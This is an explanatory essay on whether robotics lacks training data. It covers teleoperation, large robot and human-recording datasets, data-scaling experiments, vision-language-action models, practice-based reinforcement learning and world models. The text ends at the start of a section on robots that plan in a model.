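In teleoperation, a person controls a robot remotely, for example to pour water from a pitcher into a glass. The system records camera images, joint angles and motor commands throughout the task. A network then learns to predict each command from the images and angles at that moment.

The web has no stock of robot data comparable to its stock of text. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens of text, and Epoch AI estimates that about 300 trillion tokens of good text are accessible (Potter, 2026, *How to Train Your Robot*). Video is also plentiful. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of it, including many scenes of people cooking and folding laundry. But a cooking video doesn't record how hard the cook grips the knife, and software has to estimate the position of each finger from two-dimensional images. Even a perfect estimate would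 describe a human hand, whose joints differ from a robot's.

Teleoperation records the right data, but slowly. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), Goldberg points out that eight hours of work produce only eight hours of data. Potter adds that only a fraction of that data is useful, partly because the controls are clumsy and operators often can't feel the object the robot is handling.

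### Where the 100,000 years come from

Goldberg credits the conversion from tokens to time to Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, a start-up that trains models for robots, who posted it on X in November 2024. Goldberg explains the steps in a podcast interview, Automated's *Ken Goldberg* (2025). Physical Intelligence had collected 10,000 hours of teleoperation, which he rounds to one year. He assumes that a book takes two hours to read, so the training data of Qwen, a large Chinese model, would take 1.2 billion hours to read, or 120,000 years, counting 10,000 hours as a year.

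In the editorial, the figure includes text and images, but in the interview with The Robot Report it includes only text.

Goldberg's figure is about right even for text alone, without the images. In *The Scale of Robot Training*, Sawtell-Rickson (2026) assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens per word, or 23,400 tokens an hour. The largest models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Reading 20 trillion at that speed would take about 855 million hours, or 97,500 years without sleep.

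The size of the shortfall depends on which language model robots are supposed to match. A person would need about 9,750 years to read the 2 trillion tokens used to train Llama 2, and about 1,500 years to read the 300 billion used to train GPT-3. Nobody knows whether a general-purpose robot needs either amount.

### The largest collections

Published datasets have grown slowly in recent years. In 2023, 21 institutions pooled their recordings to create Open X-Embodiment, according to Davison's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*. For DROID, which became one of its main components, 50 people on three continents recorded robots in realistic settings, including graduate students' homes. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks is now ABC-130K, according to Understanding AI. The start-up XDOF released it with researchers from Berkeley. Kryden's *The data shortage is now a business*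 gives its exact size.

| Published dataset | Size | Robots | Collection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's grasping robots, 2016 | Over 800,000 grasp attempts | 6 to 14 at a time | 2 months |
| Google's RT-1, 2022 | About 130,000 episodes | 13 | 17 months |
| Open X-Embodiment, 2023 | Over 1 million episodes, about 2,000 hours | 22 types | Pooled within a few months |
| DROID, 2024 | About 76,000 episodes, 350 hours | 18 | 12 months |
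| AgiBot World, 2025, from a Shanghai data centre | About 1 million episodes, 3,000 hours | About 100 | Not stated |
| ABC-130K, 2026 | 130,919 episodes, 3,598 hours | Two-armed stations, number not stated | Not stated |

The number of episodes is a poor measure of a dataset's size. ABC-130K has an eighth as many episodes as Open X-Embodiment but almost twice as many hours of data, because its episodes last 99 seconds on average, compared with about seven seconds in Open X-Embodiment.

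Companies claim much larger collections, and outsiders can't check most of the figures.

| Company and date of claim | Hours | What the company recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence, 2024 | 10,000 | Teleoperated robots, in about a year |
| Ambi Robotics, 2025 | About 190,000 (22 years) | Robots sorting packages, over four years |
| Scale AI, 2025 | Over 100,000 | Teleoperated and autonomous robots, within the year |
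| Generalist AI, November 2025 | 270,000 | People wearing grippers |
| Generalist AI, April 2026 | 500,000 | People wearing grippers |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | 100,000 | People holding grippers |
| Xiaomi, July 2026 | 7,200 | Robots in real homes |
| Riemann, August 2026 | 232,000 | Not stated |
| Dyna Robotics, August 2026 | Over 1 million | First-person video of people |
| NVIDIA, November 2026 | 1 million, with 100,000 released | First-person video with head and hand tracking |

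The largest totals of robot training data come from people doing tasks without a robot. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports 270,000 hours of handling objects in homes, warehouses and workplaces, under the heading "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data". The company's *GEN-1* raises the total to half a million. Digitec's *Robot folds laundry, packs parcels* explains that people wear the company's grippers while they do manual tasks, and the grippers record images and small movements. It is unclear whether Generalist has reached half a million hours, because The Daily Upside's *Can $2 Billion Startup Generalist AI Solve the Robot Training Conundrum?* still described that number as a goal two months after the announcement.

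Xiaomi (2026) collected its 100,000 hours of data with handheld grippers, about 14 times as many hours as it collected with its own robots in homes. Dyna Robotics (2026) used no robot data in pretraining. The NVIDIA figures come from *NVIDIA opens 100,000 hours of human motion data* (O’Shei, 2026). O’Shei notes that hand tracking makes it feasible to convert the movements for different robot bodies, although the recordings contain no data on motor torque or touch.

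China also has large teleoperation sites, where a reporter for Understanding AI watched men in virtual-reality headsets steer humanoid robots to open fridges and sweep up rubbish. 量子位's *冲刺全球首个100万小时具身数据！三家国产公司，联手了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology press, says the start-up Riemann aims to collect a million hours of data by the end of 2026. Riemann is working with a simulation company and a motion-capture company, so the total will probably mix several kinds of data. The same article cites an estimate that only about 500,000 hours of high-quality interaction data exist worldwide. Generalist alone claims that much, so either the two figures count different things or one of them is wrong.

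Ambi's 22 years is the largest amount of data from actual robots claimed here. Goldberg mentions his company's collection in the same editorial that puts the largest teleoperated dataset at one year. He has good reason to treat them separately, since sorting packages involves much less variety than folding towels and making coffee.

### Would it really take 100,000 years?

The figure of 100,000 years at current rates assumes that data collection never speeds up. In the Automated interview, Goldberg himself calls the comparison "somewhat naive" and says he doesn't expect the gap to take that long to close. The table shows how growth in collection would change the time needed, assuming that one year's worth of data is collected in the first year.

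| Growth in yearly collection | Time to reach 100,000 years of data | Robots running nonstop in the final year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 years | 1 |
| Doubling every year | About 17 years | About 65,000 |
| Tenfold every year | About 6 years | 100,000 |

The growth rate depends on which datasets are counted. The largest published dataset had about 2,000 hours in 2023 and 3,598 in 2026, an increase of roughly 20% a year. At that rate, public data would take about another 60 years to reach Goldberg's target. Generalist's claimed total nearly doubled in five months, and if that continued, it would reach the target in about five years. But two figures from one company are weak evidence of a trend, and such fast growth usually slows.

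The target is large, but a big industry could reach it. About 440,000 people working full time with wearable grippers could record 100,000 years of movement in a year.

It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* estimates a much shorter wait than Goldberg does. The essay assumes that a robot collects one useful token per camera frame at ten frames a second, so collecting 2 trillion tokens would take about 6,300 years. It raises this to 70,000 years because no robot produces useful data all the time, then divides by 1,000 for a fleet of robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for videos of people, which leaves 0.7 years.

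The division by 1,000 is sound if the robots do different things. The other two divisions are much less reliable because they rest on the proportions in which researchers mixed their data, and those proportions don't show whether one kind of data can replace another. The essay acknowledges that the benefits of simulated data and human video might not be additive, and that robots may need more real recordings of contact.

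Its figure for running the fleet for a year, about a billion dollars, is also a guess rather than a measured price. That would be about $114 an hour for each robot if they all ran day and night, or more than $1,100 per useful hour if only a tenth of the time produced good data. These estimates may help explain why companies prefer to record people with grippers.

Robot hardware has become cheaper. According to It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a research group once paid about $30,000 for a single arm, while a complete mobile kit with four arms now costs slightly more.

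### Are hours the right unit?

*It Can Think* reports that the world's factories had over four million industrial robots in 2023. If all of them recorded everything they did, they would produce 100,000 years of data in about nine days, but almost all of it would show the same welds and painted panels. The shortage is therefore more of variety than of hours, and counting robots or years of recording doesn't measure variety.

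Robots look far less short of data when it is counted in tokens instead of hours. Hugging Face's *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data* calculates that one video camera generates a million tokens in 32.8 seconds and would match a text collection of 15 trillion tokens in 15.6 years. A person would need about 73,000 years to read the same text. But successive video frames are nearly identical and repeat much more than successive words do, so It Can Think counts only one useful token in each frame. The reading time works out to 6.5 tokens a second, which happens to be close to the ten that It Can Think assumes, but neither figure measures how much a robot can learn in an hour.

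A recording can also lack the information that matters most. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, argued in a 2025 essay that today's humanoid robots won't learn dexterity from watching people, because the data leave out touch. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and a person with numbed fingertips struggles to light a match even while looking at it. Developers of speech and image recognition could draw on decades of work on capturing sound and pictures, Brooks says, but nothing similar exists for touch. If he is right, collecting more video would not solve the problem.

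Some datasets do include touch. RH20T, which the roboticist Hao-Shu Fang began in 2021, has more than 110,000 robot sequences with force, sound and touch readings, recorded during tasks such as plugging in USB cables and cutting vegetables. Fang told Davison that these recordings let a model learn when contact begins and how it changes.

Brooks's argument applies less to simpler tasks. The Dwarkesh Podcast points out that a person can learn to steer an unfamiliar robot arm within hours. Operators often do this with little or no sense of touch, so touch can't be strictly necessary for the tasks they manage. But they are much clumsier than people using their own hands, so a robot that copies them will learn from clumsy examples.

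People also learn from far less data than current models do. By the podcast's estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Reading that many at roughly the speed Goldberg assumed would take slightly less than a year, which is about the length of the robot dataset he called comparatively tiny. If Generalist does have half a million hours of data, that would fill more than 85 years of waking life.

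The comparison with people has limits. Evolution gives a foal the body and reflexes to stand within hours of birth, and a child learns by choosing her own actions and feeling the results instead of studying recordings of somebody else. The 100,000-year gap is still an estimate of how much more data today's training methods might need if robotics resembles language, but a method that learned as efficiently as a child would need much less.

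### Will data solve robotics?

In May 2025, six roboticists debated this question at a conference in Atlanta, with Goldberg as moderator. *Science Robotics* published the debate that August as *Data will solve robotics and automation* (Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2025). MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics* summarizes both sides.

Daniela Rus and Russ Tedrake of MIT argued for data. Rus said that equations work well in controlled settings but fail outside them, and that no model derived from basic physics can capture a task like folding laundry. Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of different sizes and firmness. As his team added demonstrations of more tasks, the robot began to recover from its own mistakes in ways that engineers previously had to program.

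Leslie Kaelbling of MIT, Aude Billard of EPFL in Switzerland and Frank Park of Seoul National University defended mathematical models. Kaelbling warned that systems without them may work "until they suddenly don't". Billard argued that the analogy with language fails because real-world robot data are scarce and physical tasks vary without limit. Park added that knowledge of forces and motion can guide data collection. Animesh Garg of Georgia Tech favoured combining such models with data. He said robots trained only on raw data had struggled with unusual cases that a physics-based model could anticipate.

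Tedrake also thinks robots will probably need both, so the sides disagree less than the title suggests, and mainly over which should come first. Billard's point about scarcity is weaker now that companies can record people for hundreds of thousands of hours, but her point about variety still holds, because those recordings may not include the rare situations in which a robot fails.

Goldberg proposes using engineering to get the data. He accepts that systems trained mainly on data will eventually win, but expects them to arrive too slowly for investors and the public. Until then, he would build robots from separate modules for tasks such as planning a movement or filtering a sensor signal, and add learning where it helps. Engineers can test and repair each module separately, which makes the robot reliable enough to sell. The robot then records data while it works, and its developers use the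 data to improve it and teach it related skills.

Ambi followed this path. An early neural network, trained on a purpose-built dataset, picked up packages successfully more than 90% of the time, which made the machines worth buying. The company recorded every package, at first partly to help with maintenance. It later realized that the recordings could train better models, and it has used about 1% of them to train a large model that picks more accurately than its predecessor. It also used images from the warehouses to develop a new machine that stacks packages on pallets.

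The method works best where mistakes do little harm. A warehouse can tolerate dropping several percent of its packages, but a silicon wafer may be worth tens of thousands of dollars, and a home robot that tips over a tray of hot soup could burn someone. Goldberg therefore expects robots to move from warehouses to factories, then to hospitals, and finally to homes. Customers effectively pay for the data at each stage, but the earliest stages provide the least varied data.

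Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that the remaining difficulty is a chicken-and-egg problem. A robot has to be useful before anyone will put it to work, but making it useful takes a lot of data. Ambi avoided this problem by choosing a narrow task, but no narrow task supplies the experience needed for general housework.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, is more optimistic. He told Automated that collecting real-world data is feasible, though many researchers once assumed it wasn't, and he too wants robots to improve through use. His median estimate for robots that can run a household on their own is 2030, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast. Goldberg told The Robot Report that humanoid butlers and surgeons won't arrive within ten years. Each man has a company that would benefit from the approach he prefers. They agree that working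 robots should eventually supply much of the data, and their disagreement is mostly about how much a robot has to learn before it can start work.

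## Does more robot data help, and what can stand in for it?

Experiments can settle part of the disagreement between Levine and Goldberg. If data are the limit, a robot should improve when researchers add recordings and change nothing else. Robots do improve, but mostly when the new recordings show places and objects they haven't seen. More repetitions in the same place soon stop helping. Cheaper kinds of data can also replace many of the robot recordings.

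More data won't fix inadequate hardware. If a skilled person can't do a task by steering the robot remotely, the gripper, motors or sensors are probably the problem. If the person succeeds but the robot fails on its own, the fault is in the policy.

### From pictures and an instruction to motion

Most of these robots learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, each paired with an instruction such as "put the plate in the sink". Training adjusts the network to make the recorded motions as probable as possible, by maximizing the average of

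log π(a | o, ℓ)

Here o is what the robot senses, ℓ is the instruction, and a is the next short stretch of motion. The formula has no reward term, so the network learns what operators did but not whether it worked.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, starts from a network that has already learned from images and text on the web. Google DeepMind's RT-2 established the approach in 2023 by treating robot motions as another kind of text for such a network to write. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe a later VLA from Physical Intelligence, which controls a wheeled robot with two arms:

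1. The program converts the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint positions into tokens, the units a language model works with.
2. The network writes the next small step in words, such as "pick up the plate".
3. A smaller part of the network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in ten rounds into targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels.
4. Simple controllers move the robot towards these targets, which change 50 times a second.
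5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

The action expert learns through flow matching. During training, the program mixes a recorded motion with random noise, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise to the motion. Suppose the recording puts a joint at 0.6 and the noise is −0.4. The difference is 1.0, so ten steps of 0.1 lead from the noise to the recorded position.

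A network that starts from noise can produce different motions in the same situation. If half the operators reached around a glass on the left and half on the right, a network that learned only the average motion would drive the gripper into the glass.

### New places help more than repetition

*Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study from Tsinghua University and two institutes in Shanghai, examines the effects of data variety and quantity separately. The researchers recorded people pouring water from a bottle into a mug and putting a computer mouse on its mat. For each task, they recorded 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places, using a different bottle or mouse in each place. They trained policies on demonstrations from 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of these places, using all or some of the demonstrations, and tested them with two new objects in each of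 eight new places.

Testers gave up to three points for each step of a task, and the score S is the share of possible points earned. They chose the policy for each attempt at random and started every policy from the same positions, which reduced the influence of their expectations. Across all its experiments, the team collected over 40,000 demonstrations and ran more than 15,000 attempts on a physical robot.

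The shortfall from a perfect score roughly followed a power law:

1 − S = β ÷ X^α

X is the number of places, each with its own object, and β and α are constants the researchers fitted to the results. On the mouse task, the recommended 32 places gave a score of about 0.93. The curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places, which is 37 times as many for a shortfall about a seventh as large. The prediction is uncertain because the researchers fitted the curve to only six points and did not test it with that many places.

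Extra demonstrations in the same places soon stopped helping. Scores levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per place, whether the data came from 8, 16 or 32 places. The largest collection had over 6,400 demonstrations of each task from 16 places, but about 800 were enough to reach the plateau, and the rest added almost nothing.

The team then tried the recipe of 32 places and 50 demonstrations on two new tasks, folding a towel and unplugging a charger. Four people collected all the data in one afternoon. The policies succeeded in 87.5% and 90% of attempts in places they had never seen.

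One afternoon is far less than 100,000 years, but each of these policies could do only one simple task. The researchers expect that a policy that can do new tasks would need recordings of thousands of different tasks, and that more delicate handling might take more than 50 demonstrations per place.

Black and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a robot that tidies kitchens and bedrooms. They varied the number of locations in its household recordings from 3 to 104 while keeping the amount of data constant. Performance on four tasks, including making a bed and putting dishes in the sink, generally rose with the number of locations. In mock rooms it had not seen, the version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control version trained on data from those rooms.

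Physical Intelligence also tested the robot in three real homes, where it carried out tasks such as putting laundry in a basket. These are the company's own results, based on ten attempts per task. A robot that fails one time in five would succeed in at least nine of ten attempts more than a third of the time, so small differences between such scores could easily be due to chance.

The household recordings totaled only about 400 hours. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, such as different robots and the web. Without those sources the robot did much worse, even when its training included data from the test rooms.

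### What hundreds of thousands of hours bought

Generalist AI tested the effect of data quantity on a much larger scale. It pretrained versions of its GEN-0 model on different fractions of its 270,000 hours of recordings, then trained each version further on 16 sets of tasks. More pretraining data reduced the error in predicting the next motion on all 16. The error fell as a power law of the number of recorded motion sequences.

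The Tsinghua researchers found that prediction error often failed to track a robot's real-world performance, so they relied on physical tests. Generalist AI also ran blind comparisons on real robots, and more pretraining raised success rates there too. But its best results, up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all the pretraining data with over 550 hours of recordings of the tasks themselves.

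Network size also mattered. A one-billion-parameter version of GEN-0 soon stopped improving, while versions with six and seven billion parameters kept improving with more data. A group with too few chips to train a large model could therefore wrongly conclude that more data doesn't help. These results fit poorly with the company's claim that robotics is no longer limited by data, since the larger models were still improving as the data grew.

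GEN-1, the successor from April 2026, did much better on three tasks for which Generalist AI gives a full comparison:

| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The improvement from the first column to the second is good evidence for pretraining, because the design stayed the same. The improvement from GEN-0 to GEN-1 is harder to interpret because Generalist AI added computing, better algorithms and reinforcement learning as well as data, and the comparison can't separate their effects. The company also says some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

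Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, describes a model that had been in pretraining for over eight months. The model can attempt a new task after one recorded demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to the network. Across ten short tasks, such as opening a zipper or a jar, it succeeded 59% of the time. Brief training on five minutes of demonstrations per task raised this to 83%.

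That training consisted of ten small updates, which changed the network's weights by less than 0.15%. Generalist takes this as a sign that the model already had most of the skill. If so, a large, general dataset reduces the amount of data needed for each new task, as it did for language models. All these figures come from the company's own tests and still need outside confirmation.

### What web images and text supply

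Web data contains few motor commands, but a network can learn from it what a plate or a drying rack looks like. In the Tsinghua water-pouring test, a policy scored 0.90 when its vision network was pretrained on a large collection of images and 0.03 when the same network started untrained. The policy scored zero when the researchers kept the pretrained network fixed, so the network still had to adapt to the robot's task.

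When the task was pouring water, enlarging the policy's vision network raised its score from 0.66 to 0.90, while enlarging the part that produces motions did not improve the score.

Black and colleagues tested how much web data helps by removing it from their robot's later training, although the underlying network had already been pretrained on web data. The robot's performance on household tasks didn't change significantly, but the robot became much worse at following requests for kinds of object that were missing from the robot recordings. Web data seems to help a robot choose the right object more than it helps the robot move.

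Web pretraining may be unnecessary with enough recordings of physical interaction. Generalist AI says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on half a million hours of its own recordings. Few groups could afford that, and most will find it cheaper to start from a web-pretrained network that already recognises household objects.

### Borrowing from other robots

Different robots have different numbers of joints, so their recordings can't be combined as they are. Black and colleagues convert each movement to a common scale from −1 to 1 and fill the unused places with zeros when a robot has fewer joints. They also give the network a short text label indicating whether the numbers describe joint positions or the gripper's position.

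Their tests show that this pooling helps. They had recorded simple arms fixed to tables in many homes, as well as various robots in laboratories. Removing either set of recordings made the mobile robot significantly worse at household tasks, and removing both made it worse still. The fixed arms also made it easier to collect varied data, because people could carry them to new homes much more easily than a mobile robot.

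In April 2026, Physical Intelligence reported a more ambitious transfer, in which a new robot folded laundry although the training data contained no examples of that robot folding laundry (*π0.7*, 2026). The company describes such results as first signs of an ability to recombine skills. These results also come from its own tests.

Walking policies can transfer between much more varied bodies. Ai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a single policy on about 1,000 simulated robots, including humanoids and machines with four or six legs. The policy then controlled real robots without further training, even when the researchers restricted some of the robots' joints. Like other results from simulated training, this is weaker evidence about hands.

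Pooling data from different robots can't supply examples of a movement that none of them can make. Most of the robots in these tests have two-jaw grippers, so a thousand hours of their recordings contain little about rolling a pen between the fingers.

### People with grippers in their hands

The Tsinghua researchers recorded their demonstrations with UMI, a hand-held gripper with a camera. Software calculates the gripper's path from how the scene moves in the video, and a robot with a similar gripper can learn to follow the same kind of path.

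A person can carry a gripper into another room and start recording almost immediately, which made the one-afternoon collection possible. The method's weakness is its position estimate, which can fail in front of blank surfaces. About 90% of the recordings were usable, and even these contained small errors.

People also work faster this way than by teleoperation, partly because they feel some of the object's resistance directly. According to Generalist AI, delay and a poor view also slow remote operators.

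Generalist AI says it pretrained GEN-1 without any robot recordings, and that each result it presents needed only about one hour of robot data. At that rate, a hundred tasks would need about 100 hours, a small fraction of the robot time that earlier projects used. The company still had to collect the half a million hours of data from people. It replaced scarce robots with cheaper equipment and paid labour, which lowers the cost of data but doesn't eliminate it.

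A recording from a gripper also leaves out the robot's arm. A person can reach into the back of a cupboard by bending at the waist, while a robot arm bolted to a table may not be able to follow the same path. The model has to learn from the hour of robot data which movements the arm can make.

### Watching people through a camera

First-person video is even cheaper to collect, since a person only has to wear a camera while working with bare hands. But it lacks the same information as cooking videos on the web, so a robot can learn the goal and the order of the steps from it more easily than how to grip the objects.

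Physical Intelligence reported in December 2025 that robot models become better at applying what they learn from human video to robot tasks as they are scaled up. This would make video more useful to groups that already have a large model and plenty of robot data. Video would then supplement robot recordings, but would be a poor replacement for them for groups just starting out.

Generalist says GEN-1.5 can sometimes repeat a task after a person performs it with bare hands in front of the robot's cameras, but gives no success rate for this. The 59% average can't be used instead, because the company describes the demonstrations behind it as recordings made with grippers or by the robot itself.

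Companies such as Dyna Robotics have bet that they can pretrain models using only video of people. The published evidence supports a weaker claim, that video can add variety to the training data of a model that also learns from robots. Developers can also use video to train models that predict what will happen next.

### A robot that practises

A robot can improve on the clumsy human demonstrations it learned from by trying the task itself, but millions of attempts are impractical on a real robot. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe in *π∗0.6* how Physical Intelligence improved robots this way with a few hundred attempts.

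The method has four stages:

1. The robot attempts the task, and people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. An operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The prediction, with a minus sign, is the value V of the situation.
3. The program uses the change in value to label each action as better or worse than expected.
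4. The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with this label as an extra input. In use, the robot always receives the label for a good action.

Suppose a robot folding a shirt has an estimated 600 steps to go, so V is −600. Fifty steps later, the estimate is 500. Each step costs 1 point, so the advantage of those 50 steps is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50. The robot is 50 steps ahead of the original estimate, or one second at 50 steps a second. If a sleeve had slipped and the new estimate were 700, the advantage would be −50 − 700 + 600 = −150, and the robot would learn from the slip as an example of a bad action.

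Amin and colleagues combined human corrections with attempts that the robot made without help. They explain that corrections alone were not enough because an operator who takes over disrupts the task, can't intervene equally well every time, and does little to improve speed.

Practice more than doubled how many times per hour the robot successfully made espresso or folded varied laundry, and roughly halved its failures. The company also had the robot make espresso for 13 hours and fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

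The amount of practice was small. For T-shirts and shorts, four robots together made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with each attempt limited to 200 seconds. A round therefore took at most 17 hours of robot time, not counting setup. After two rounds, the robots folded 50% more garments per hour, without any human corrections. Box assembly used 960 attempts per round, and its speed fell after the first round before doubling after the second.

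But the robot practiced after pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and it learned each task separately. The method needed fewer demonstrations, but it still took human time because people had to judge the results.

In March 2026 Physical Intelligence announced a method that it says speeds up precise tasks with only a few hours of data. If that result holds elsewhere, a robot could finish its training at the customer's site.

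### How reliable and how fast are these robots?

| System | Test | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua policies, 2024 | Four simple tasks in new places | 85% to 92.5% | Not stated |
| Amin and colleagues, 2025 | Boxes, coffee and simple laundry | Above 90% | Box assembled, labelled and stacked within 10 minutes |
| GEN-1, April 2026 | Three repetitive tasks | 99% | Box folded in 12.1 seconds |
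| GEN-1.5, August 2026 | Ten short tasks, one demonstration each | 59% | Not stated |

The developers ran all of these tests themselves, so none is independent. The rows measure different things. Amin and colleagues counted the whole job, including labelling the box and placing it in a crate, while Generalist AI timed only the folding. Generalist AI reports that the earlier robots took about 34 seconds, but the one that had learned through practice folded a different box.

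Even a 99% success rate may not be enough for unattended work. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds attempts about 300 an hour, so it would spoil about three of them. Someone has to notice and clear each failure before it stops the line.

Generalist AI also reports long unbroken runs, including folding more than 200 boxes and packing blocks 1,800 times. A robot with a 99% success rate would have about a 13% chance of folding 200 boxes in a row and about a one in 70 million chance of packing blocks 1,800 times in a row, so the block packing must be far more reliable than 99%. But these runs are hard to generalize from because the company chose which ones to show.

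An independent test would need to use tasks the developer did not choose, in unfamiliar rooms, and run several systems in random order from the same starting positions. Physical Intelligence released the weights of its first general model, π0, in February 2025, so outside laboratories can test it on their own robots. In October 2026 the company opened its latest models to outside developers through an online service, which should make it easier to test newer systems independently.

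### Different tasks run into different limits

Robots learning to tidy unfamiliar rooms mainly lacked variety in their training data, and recording in about a hundred locations did much to fix this. Sending a simple recording device to more homes would probably help more than recording twice as many hours in the same ones. Rare events are harder to cover. A hundred homes may include no broken glass in the sink, and the average scores in these tests are weak evidence of how a robot would handle it.

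When a robot already succeeds most of the time, the learning algorithm can matter more than additional demonstrations. Amin and colleagues trained two established methods on the same practice data as their own method. With either one, the robot completed far fewer garments per hour and struggled to improve on its performance before practice. More data of the same kind would have helped little if those methods couldn't learn from what they already had.

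Most of the recordings leave out touch, which Brooks considers essential for dexterity. A robot folding a shirt can work without it by looking and trying again. For tasks that don't allow this, developers need better touch sensors and recordings that include the sensors' readings.

If even an expert operator can't do a task with a robot, the hardware is the limit. For example, if a two-jawed gripper can't thread a needle under human control, its owners should replace it before they pay for more recordings. GEN-1, however, could work faster than the people who had demonstrated its tasks, so the arms did not limit the demonstrators' speed.

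## Can a learned model of the world replace a simulator?

A video of someone pouring tea shows what happens to tea when a pot tilts, even though it contains no motor commands for a robot to copy. A world model is a network that learns to predict such outcomes. Given recent images and an action, it predicts the next image or a compressed description of it. Researchers can then train a policy on these predictions without writing the physics by hand.

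Similarly, the hotel guest with the notebook of earlier showers could work out from its entries how the shower behaves, then imagine the effect of different turns of the tap.

World models already let policies learn some tasks with little or no real-world practice, but nobody has yet shown that a general world model can replace a physics simulator in robotics. According to Google's *Ask a Techspert*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber popularized the idea of world models.

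### The Dreamer method

Dreamer is a series of systems by Danijar Hafner and various colleagues. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, describe Dreamer 4, which learns in four stages:

1. A network encodes each recorded image as a much shorter list of numbers. It learns to do this by redrawing the image from the list, often with parts of the original hidden.
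2. A second network learns to predict the next list from the earlier ones and the action. Further training teaches it to predict rewards and to copy the actions people chose, which gives the policy a starting point.
3. The program picks a moment from the recordings and continues it in imagination. The policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the result, and the two alternate for a short stretch.
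4. The program scores the imagined stretch and updates the policy to make the better actions more likely.

The score has to include rewards that would come after the stretch ends. A value network estimates these, and the program works backwards from the end using

R = r + γ[(1 − λ)v + λR′]

Here r is the predicted reward for an action, v is the estimated value of the situation it leads to, and R′ is the score already calculated from that situation onwards. A higher λ gives more weight to the imagined rewards and less to the value network. If r is 0, v is 2, R′ is 3, λ is 0.5 and γ is 1, then R is 2.5. If the value network had estimated only 2.2 before the action, the update makes that action more likely.

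Earlier versions of Dreamer ran the improved policy in the real environment to collect more experience, then repeated the cycle. Dreamer 4 learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

Other systems use a world model to plan. EfficientZero, from 2021, searches through possible futures much as AlphaZero did, but it uses a network's predictions in place of the rules of the game.

### Two hours of Atari

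The usual test of how much practice a system needs limits it to 100,000 decisions in each of 26 Atari games. This is just under two hours of play per game, one five-hundredth of the 38 days DQN used in 2015.

*EfficientZero V2* (2024) compares most of the systems below. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021), the original EfficientZero paper, gives DQN's results on the same games. A score of 0 means random play, and 1 means human-level play.

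| System | Use of a world model | Play per game | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 2015 | None | 38 days | 2.20 | 0.96 |
| SimPLe, 2019 | Practice | 2 hours | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | Planning | 2 hours | 1.94 | 1.09 |
| DreamerV3, 2023 | Practice | 2 hours | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| BBF, 2023 | Neither practice nor planning | 2 hours | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2, 2024 | Planning | 2 hours | 2.43 | 1.29 |

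Within five years, the best system went from scoring well below humans to scoring above DQN, but the mean scores exaggerate this improvement. EfficientZero V2 scored 400 in Breakout, where the human scored about 30, and that game alone adds half a point to its mean. It beat the human in 15 of the 26 games, but scored zero in Freeway and less than 5% of the human's score in Seaquest.

Systems that practise inside a world model have improved too. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) lists mean scores rising from 0.33 for SimPLe to 1.46 for DIAMOND, a 2024 system that generates detailed images. Its figure for SimPLe differs from the one in the table above, which is why small differences between papers mean little.

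BBF, which replaced much of the play with computation, suggests that world models were not essential to this progress. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its most important ingredients were a larger network and more updates for each observation. Like a world model, BBF learns to predict its own future internal descriptions of the game, but it never practises on those predictions.

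BBF's exact score is uncertain. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (2023), which introduced BBF, reports an average of 1.045 over the middle half of its results, slightly ahead of EfficientZero's 1.020. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports only 0.84 on the same measure when BBF was run again, and 0.96 for a version that combined several networks.

*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest median among the methods it compares, also without a world model. But it doesn't cite EfficientZero or EfficientZero V2, so the comparison probably leaves out the strongest competitors. EfficientZero V2 therefore still has the best documented result here.

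Atari emulators are free and fast, so reducing the amount of play needed to learn a game has little practical value. On a robot, learning in two hours instead of 38 days could determine whether anyone tries the experiment.

### Robots that plan or practise in a model

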